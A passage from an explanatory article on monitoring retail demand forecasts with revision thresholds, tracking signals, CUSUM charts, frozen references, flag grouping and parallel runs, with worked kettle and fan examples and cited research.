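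The remedy is to also compare each new forecast with a fixed one, such as the first forecast for December. This comparison needs a wider threshold than the weekly one, because ten weeks of ordinary news move a forecast further than one week's. If weekly revisions are independent, their total typically grows with the square root of the number of weeks, so a 10% threshold for one week corresponds to about 24% for six weeks and 32% for ten. The kettle's forecast would cross the wider threshold in the sixth week, when it is up by 27%.

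Published figures suggest the square root is a fair guide. In *On Forecast Stability*, Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues (2023) measured how much forecasts for 48,000 monthly series changed between runs. For each of five forecasting methods, the average change since the first forecast for a month was 1.5 to 1.7 times the average change since the previous run. Given the ages of the forecasts they compared, independent revisions of equal size would give a ratio of about 1.6. A model that reacts slowly to new data needs a wider threshold than the square root gives, because its revisions tend to continue in the same direction.

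A long run of revisions in one direction is the main sign of drift. If rises and falls are equally likely, the chance of ten in a row in the same direction is 1 in 512, so about 20 of the retailer's 10,000 items would show such a run by luck. That is few enough for a planner to check them all.

### Adding up the errors

A forecast can also become wrong because it stays the same when demand changes. Suppose a planner has fixed the kettle's forecast at 25 a week. A rival shop then closes, and sales rise to about 30. The revision is zero every week, so comparing the forecast with a fixed reference won't reveal the problem. Each weekly error is small, but most now have the same sign, and a test that adds up the errors can detect this.

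The older of two common tests is the tracking signal:

tracking signal = sum of errors / MAD

MAD is again the mean absolute deviation. According to SAP's *Monitoring the Selected Forecast Model*, the software calculates this signal with every forecast because the pattern of an item's sales can change over time. Infor offers a similar check as a second alarm, which compares the mean forecast error with a multiple of the MAD and so complements its alarm for single large deviations.

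The other test is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps one total for forecasts that are too low and another for forecasts that are too high:

upper sum = max(0, previous upper sum + error − k)

lower sum = max(0, previous lower sum − error − k)

The allowance k removes a little from each total every week, so ordinary errors don't build up. A common choice is half the shift the user wants to detect. Either total triggers an alarm when it exceeds a limit, h.

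Suppose the kettle's errors normally have a MAD of 4 units and a standard deviation of 5. To detect a shift of 5 units, the retailer sets k at 2.5 and h at 20. Sales rise in week 3:

| Week | Error | Sum of errors | Tracking signal | Upper CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | −2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | +6 | 4 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | +4 | 8 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | +8 | 16 | 4.0 | 10.5 |
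| 6 | +3 | 19 | 4.75 | 11.0 |
| 7 | +7 | 26 | 6.5 | 15.5 |
| 8 | +9 | 35 | 8.75 | 22.0 |

No single error exceeds 12 units (three MADs), so a check on individual errors would not flag any of them. A tracking signal with a limit of 4 triggers an alarm in week 6, and the CUSUM triggers one in week 8.

The tracking signal is faster here, but it also raises more false alarms. Nothing resets its running sum to zero, so the signal can move far from zero even when the forecast is sound. If errors are independent and normally distributed, after 16 weeks the signal has a standard deviation of 5 and a 42% chance of being beyond a limit of ±4. The retailer would have to reset the sum regularly or widen the limit as the weeks pass.

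With these settings, the CUSUM raises a false alarm about once every 168 weeks for each item, or about 60 a week across 10,000 items. Raising h to 25 cuts false alarms to about 22 a week but lengthens the average time to detect a 5-unit shift from roughly 8 weeks to 10. A check that flags single errors beyond three standard deviations would raise about 27 false alarms a week and take 44 weeks on average to detect the same shift.

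Neither test would do much to detect the faulty tills, because the same tills supply the sales figures. Recorded sales rise along with the forecast, so the errors stay small. The retailer needs the fixed reference to catch that kind of drift.

### Why published limits can mislead

A third test, Trigg's tracking signal, gives recent errors more weight. It divides a smoothed error by a smoothed absolute error:

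smoothed error = α × error + (1 − α) × previous smoothed error

smoothed absolute error = α × size of error + (1 − α) × previous smoothed absolute error

The result lies between −1 and +1, and values near either end mean that most recent errors have the same sign. According to Baylor University's textbook notes, *Monitoring and Revising Forecasts*, the errors are not random when the result is beyond a limit of 0.5 if α is 0.1, or 0.74 if α is 0.2.

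How often a sound forecast exceeds such a limit depends on how its errors relate to each other. By a rough calculation for α = 0.1, if errors were independent and normally distributed, about 8% of sound items would lie beyond 0.5 in any week, or 800 of the retailer's 10,000 items. The share would fall to about 2% if sales varied randomly around a steady level and the software forecast them by exponential smoothing, again with a weight of 0.1 on the latest sales. Successive errors would then partly cancel, because a high week raises the next forecast.

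Researchers noticed the problem decades ago. After Gardner's *Automatic Monitoring of Forecast Errors* (1983), McClain looked for the best way to monitor exponentially smoothed forecasts in *Dominant tracking signals* (1988). He concluded that earlier researchers had measured performance inadequately, so the available limits could produce false-alarm rates substantially different from those advertised. By his own measures, the smoothed-error signal did substantially better than a plain sum of errors. Retailers therefore need to test published limits on their own records, in the same trial they use for software defaults.

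### How an adaptive forecast hides a shift

The kettle's forecast stayed at 25 because a planner had fixed it, but most software would have adjusted it. With exponential smoothing and a weight of 0.2, each new forecast is the old one plus a fifth of the latest error. After sales rise from 25 to 30, the errors average 5 units in the first week, then 4, 3.2, 2.6 and 2 in the weeks that follow. The CUSUM deducts 2.5 units from each week's error, so on average the shift adds only about 5 units to it before the errors fall below the deduction. With a limit of 20, the test will usually miss the shift.

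If sales really have risen, the retailer wants the forecast to catch up. But the forecast adapts in the same way to a fault, such as a duplicated sales file, and within weeks the fault no longer shows up in the forecast errors.

When a feed has just broken, early detection matters more than the average wait before an alarm. *The performance of tracking signals and control charts in process monitoring* compares monitoring schemes on errors from exponential smoothing. A chart of individual errors was the most likely to detect a sudden shift early, whatever the size of the shift. A CUSUM can have a shorter average wait, because a chart of individual errors that misses the shift in the first few weeks may take years to raise an alarm.

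A better remedy is to stop the comparison from adapting. The retailer freezes a copy of the forecast at the start of each quarter, including its seasonal pattern, and calculates errors against that copy, while orders still follow the live forecast. After the shift, those errors keep averaging 5 units, so the CUSUM works as designed.

When exponential smoothing moves the forecast by a fifth of each error, the sum of the errors is always five times the forecast's total movement. A forecast that has moved by 5 units has accumulated 25 units of error. For items forecast this way, the retailer doesn't need both a running total of errors and a comparison of the live forecast with a fixed reference, because they give the same information.

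### Baselines that people reset

A fixed reference works only if it isn't changed. American weapons programmes show what can happen when it is, although their baselines are human cost estimates rather than automated forecasts.

The Nunn–McCurdy law's 15% threshold for reporting to Congress originally applied only to growth from the current baseline, so a programme could adopt a new baseline and start again from zero. A programme that did this three times, each after 14% growth, would cost 48% more than first estimated without triggering a single report. According to the Department of Defense, Congress changed the law for the 2006 budget year to stop programmes from resetting their baselines just before the 15% mark. It added a second threshold of 30% above the original baseline. For the more serious 25% breach, the second threshold is 50% above the original baseline, according to slides from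 NDIA (2008), a defence industry association.

With both thresholds in force, two baseline resets, each after 14% growth, leave a programme just under 30% above its original baseline, and a third takes it past 30%. Congress can use the current baseline to see new growth in a programme it already knows to be expensive, and the original to see the total.

The same legislation restricted when anyone could change a baseline, according to a Senate committee report reproduced by Wifcon, a website on government contracting. But Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the F-22A fighter was more than 50% above its original estimate and still did not count as a breach, because the new rules allowed the original baseline to be revised to the current one.

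The number of breaches also depended on the rules. *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, by GAO, the audit office of Congress, reports 74 breaches in 47 programmes since 1997. Breaches were more frequent in 2001, 2005, 2006 and 2009, which coincided with changes in the law or the presidency. A retailer that charts its flags should mark the date of every rule change on the chart, or it may mistake the effect of a new rule for worse forecasts.

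Planners can reset a reference too, even without meaning to evade review. If the software measures each change from the last approved forecast, a planner who approves a 9% rise to tidy up an item also raises the reference for the next change. A cluster of approvals just below the threshold is a sign of this. The software should store the first forecast for each target where no planner can overwrite it. When the business really has changed, someone other than the planner can set a new fixed reference and record why.

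### One event, thousands of flags

A threshold flags too few forecasts during slow drift and too many after a sudden shock. Suppose a heatwave raises 3,000 forecasts for fans, cold drinks and sun cream by about 40% overnight. Two planners would need thirteen weeks to review them all, and the heatwave would be over long before they finished.

A jump in the total number of flags is the first sign of a shock. The pattern of flags shows what kind of shock it is. A heatwave affects certain products in every shop, a broken data feed may affect every product in certain shops, and a price error may affect one supplier. So the software should group flags by product category, region, supplier and data source before showing them to anyone, and a planner should start with the cause of the largest group.

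To find the items that need individual attention, the retailer can remove the group's common movement by dividing each item's ratio of new to old forecast by the group's median ratio. Take three fans in a group whose median forecast has risen by 40%:

| Fan | Own change | Change relative to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Desk fan | +45% | +4% |
| Tower fan | +400% | +257% |
| Ceiling fan | 0% | −29% |

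With a 25% threshold on the relative change, the desk fan leaves the review list and the tower fan stays on it. The ceiling fan joins the list, because a fan whose forecast doesn't respond to a heatwave may have a frozen feed or a missing link to the weather data.

The common movement still needs a review, but the planner should review the model instead of the individual items. If the last three heatwaves raised fan sales by 25%, a forecast rise of 40% is too high for every fan, and the retailer should correct the weather effect once. Planners who corrected each fan by hand would choose different figures, and the next run might overwrite them all. If a data feed has broken, the retailer can use the last approved forecasts for the group until someone repairs it. Doing that in a real heatwave would leave the shops short of fans, so the planner has to find the cause before withholding the new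 forecasts.

A small random sample from each group helps her do so. If a fifth of a group's forecasts are faulty, ten reviews have an 89% chance of finding at least one. When items share a cause, checking one also gives her information about the others. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of information in a system that either issues its own forecast or asks an outside expert for one. Because the system models what the experts have in common, consulting one also updates its estimates for the others. Within one regime of the model, the share of uncertainty removed equals the square of the correlation. If the errors of two fans had a correlation of 0.8, checking one would remove 64% of the uncertainty about the other, and further checks in the same group would soon add little.

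### When reviews pile up

Even after grouping, a shock can leave more flags than the planners can clear before Friday's order. The threshold for individual review should then rise, because reviewing one forecast delays the review of another.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out how the rule should respond to a backlog. In its model, questions arrive one at a time, and a language model answers each with a stated confidence level. The system either accepts the answer or sends the question to experts, who are always right but have limited time. In the main experiments, the penalties are 1 unit for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question.

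If questions never had to wait, a review would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong answer exceeded 25%. But the experts finish a question in only 35% of rounds, so by the researchers' formula the chance of error has to exceed about 31% even when the queue is empty, and this threshold rises as the queue grows. Taking account of the queue brought no benefit when the experts were fast enough to clear each question before the next one arrived, but methods that ignored it generally did much worse when the experts were slower.

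The retailer can apply the same idea without the full model. During a backlog, the true cost of a review is what the planner could have saved by reviewing something else. Suppose she has time for 228 forecasts, and the least suspicious of the top 228 has a 40% chance of being faulty. Reviewing it saves an expected 0.4 × $400 = $160. Another forecast should take its place only if reviewing it would save at least that much, although a review is normally worthwhile if it saves more than $20. Flags for an order should leave the queue once the order has gone out.

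The experiments used mathematics and medical exam questions that arrived independently of each other, with no shock like a heatwave. The results support raising the threshold as the queue grows, but don't show how far to raise it during a shock.

Like the purchase-order classifiers, the system learns only from the cases that people review, and here the verdicts also arrive late. To avoid overestimating its accuracy after a few good results, Saketos and colleagues use the low end of the range the evidence allows until more reviews come in. This gives the retailer a reason to keep the random audit going during a shock, even with a smaller sample. The retailer should also leave shock weeks out when it estimates usual revisions, or the heatwave will widen the threshold for months.

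### Forecasts that somebody has smoothed

Flags can also disappear because the forecasting team has made the forecasts steadier. Godahewa and colleagues describe a simple way to do this for any forecasting method:

published forecast = w × previous published forecast + (1 − w) × new raw forecast

Suppose a fault raises the kettle's raw forecast from 100 to 120. Its usual revision is 7.4 units, so the threshold is 2.23 times that, or 16.5 units, and the raw forecast would trigger a flag. With w at 0.5, the published forecast rises only to 110. This 10-unit revision is below the threshold, so half of the 20-unit error goes into the order without review. If the fault persists, the next published forecasts are 115, 117.5 and nearly 119. After these four revisions, all below the threshold, almost the whole error has reached the orders.

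In the main example, halving every revision without changing the threshold would cut the flags from 368 a week to about 53. Missed errors would rise from 85 to about 147, even though the fall in flags would look like an improvement. A fall in flags soon after someone changes the forecasting software is a warning sign of this problem.

Forecast stability has value apart from accuracy when early decisions are costly to reverse. In *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026) simulated a seller who places an order three periods ahead and can change it twice, at a rising cost. They compared two equally accurate sets of forecasts, one that approached the true value from one side and one that swung from too high to too low and back. The seller earned between 0.8% and 3.5% more with the steadier set, depending on its margin and ordering strategy.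 When it waited until the last moment to order, the two sets gave the same profit.

Another reason is that users may lose confidence in a jumpy forecast and start making small, needless changes to it. Van Belle and colleagues quote Nordhaus on a forecaster who told him that a jumpier but more accurate forecast "would drive his customers crazy".

Smoothing can make forecasts steadier with little loss of accuracy. On the 48,000 monthly series, Godahewa and colleagues applied w = 0.5 to the forecasts of a neural network, N-BEATS. The average change between runs fell by 42%, and the average error rose by 0.6%. On Walmart sales data, another method became both steadier and slightly more accurate, perhaps because smoothing removed noise. But steadiness alone is little evidence of quality. Caljon, Vercauteren and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using Dynamic Loss Weighting to Boost Improvements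 in Forecast Stability* that a model that predicts zero for everything is perfectly stable.

The retailer can have steady forecasts and a working threshold if it tests the raw forecast before smoothing it. The software stores both the raw forecast and the smoothed one it publishes, compares each raw forecast with the previous raw one, and sends large revisions to a planner. Only forecasts that pass the test or that a planner has approved go into the average. Whoever repairs a fault also has to correct the stored published forecast. Otherwise, a 20-unit fault that lasts one week leaves an error of 10 units in that week's forecast, 5 in the next and 2.5 in the one after.

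Alternatively, the retailer could test the published forecast and halve the threshold. This restores most of the flags but is less precise, because the published change is half the gap between the new raw forecast and the last published one, and that gap still contains part of earlier revisions. With independent revisions and w = 0.5, the gap's standard deviation is about 15% larger than that of the raw revision.

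Some newer methods leave no raw forecast to test because they train the model itself to produce steady forecasts. Van Belle and colleagues do this by penalising changes between successive forecasts. Accepting a 1% loss of forecast quality removed 30% of the instability on the monthly series and 65% on the Walmart data. A retailer that adopts such a model can train a second copy without the penalty and use it only for review. If that costs too much, the retailer has to rely more on checks of the input data, because a fault may move the forecast less than it used to.

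### After a change of model

Replacing the model makes the old revision statistics obsolete. The first effect comes on the day of the switch, when the software compares the new model's forecast with a reference from the old one. Suppose the kettle is typical, with a usual revision of 7.4%, and the two models typically differ by 15% on the same item. The combined standard deviation is then nearly 17%, so about a third of all forecasts would cross the 16.5% threshold. The comparison would produce more than 3,000 flags in one night, even with nothing wrong with the forecasts.

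The new model also has a slower effect if it reacts more or less strongly than the old one to each week's sales. When revisions of sound forecasts grow by only 20%, false alarms at a threshold of 2.23 rise from 252 a week to about 620. If revisions shrink, the threshold flags fewer forecasts and misses more faults.

Retraining the same model more or less often can also change how steady its forecasts are, and the direction depends on the method. Van Belle and colleagues describe a study by Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024) in which exponential smoothing gave steadier forecasts when the model was re-estimated less often. For LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, less frequent updates made forecasts slightly less steady. A retailer that changes its retraining schedule may therefore find that the same threshold sends a different number of forecasts to review.

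A parallel run avoids most of these problems:

1. For about eight weeks, the retailer runs both models on the same inputs and continues to order from the old one.
2. It measures the new model's revisions against the new model's own earlier forecasts.
3. It estimates the usual revision for each group of similar items and each horizon. Twenty items over eight weeks give 160 revisions. If these are independent, the robust estimate has a standard error of about 9%, compared with 35% for the eleven revisions of a single kettle.
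4. Planners review a random sample of the new forecasts, along with those that differ most from the old model's.
5. The retailer plants faults in the new model's inputs and checks how many its threshold flags.
6. On the day of the switch, it loads the new model's latest forecasts as the references.

Eight weeks of forecasts in spring can't show what revisions are usual at Christmas. Running the new model on last year's inputs provides some of the missing data, but if the developers trained it on last year's sales, its forecasts for that year will look better than its future ones. Any estimate of the usual revisions for a season is therefore provisional until the model has been used in that season.

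Keeping the old model running for a few months after the switch is useful because it lets the retailer compare the two. Each week the retailer subtracts one model's average error size from the other's. If the models are equally good, the differences average zero. An ordinary 5% significance test, repeated every week for thirteen weeks, would have a 49% chance of at least one false alarm if the weeks were independent. Golosnoy and Okhrin study tests for this situation, which produce a result at every date and are designed to detect a real change quickly without raising false signals for a long time beforehand. For most retailers, a CUSUM of the weekly differences is enough, with a limit chosen for the whole period.

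### A monitoring schedule

Most of these checks can run automatically, but someone should be responsible for reading the results and should treat a week with unusually few flags as seriously as one with too many.

| When | What to check | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Every run | Number of flags by category, region and data source | The number is well outside the range for similar weeks last year |
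| Every week | CUSUM of errors against a frozen forecast | Either total exceeds its limit |
| Every week | Age of the review queue | Flags will still be waiting when the order goes out |
| Every month | Change since the first forecast for each target | The change exceeds the wider threshold for its age |
| Every quarter | Usual revisions by item group and horizon, and results of the random audit | Usual revisions have changed by about a fifth, or the audit finds a new kind of fault |
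| Before any change to the model, its retraining schedule or its smoothing | Parallel run | The flag rate or the share of planted faults caught has changed |
| Every year | Replay of the past year, with current costs | Another threshold would have been clearly cheaper |
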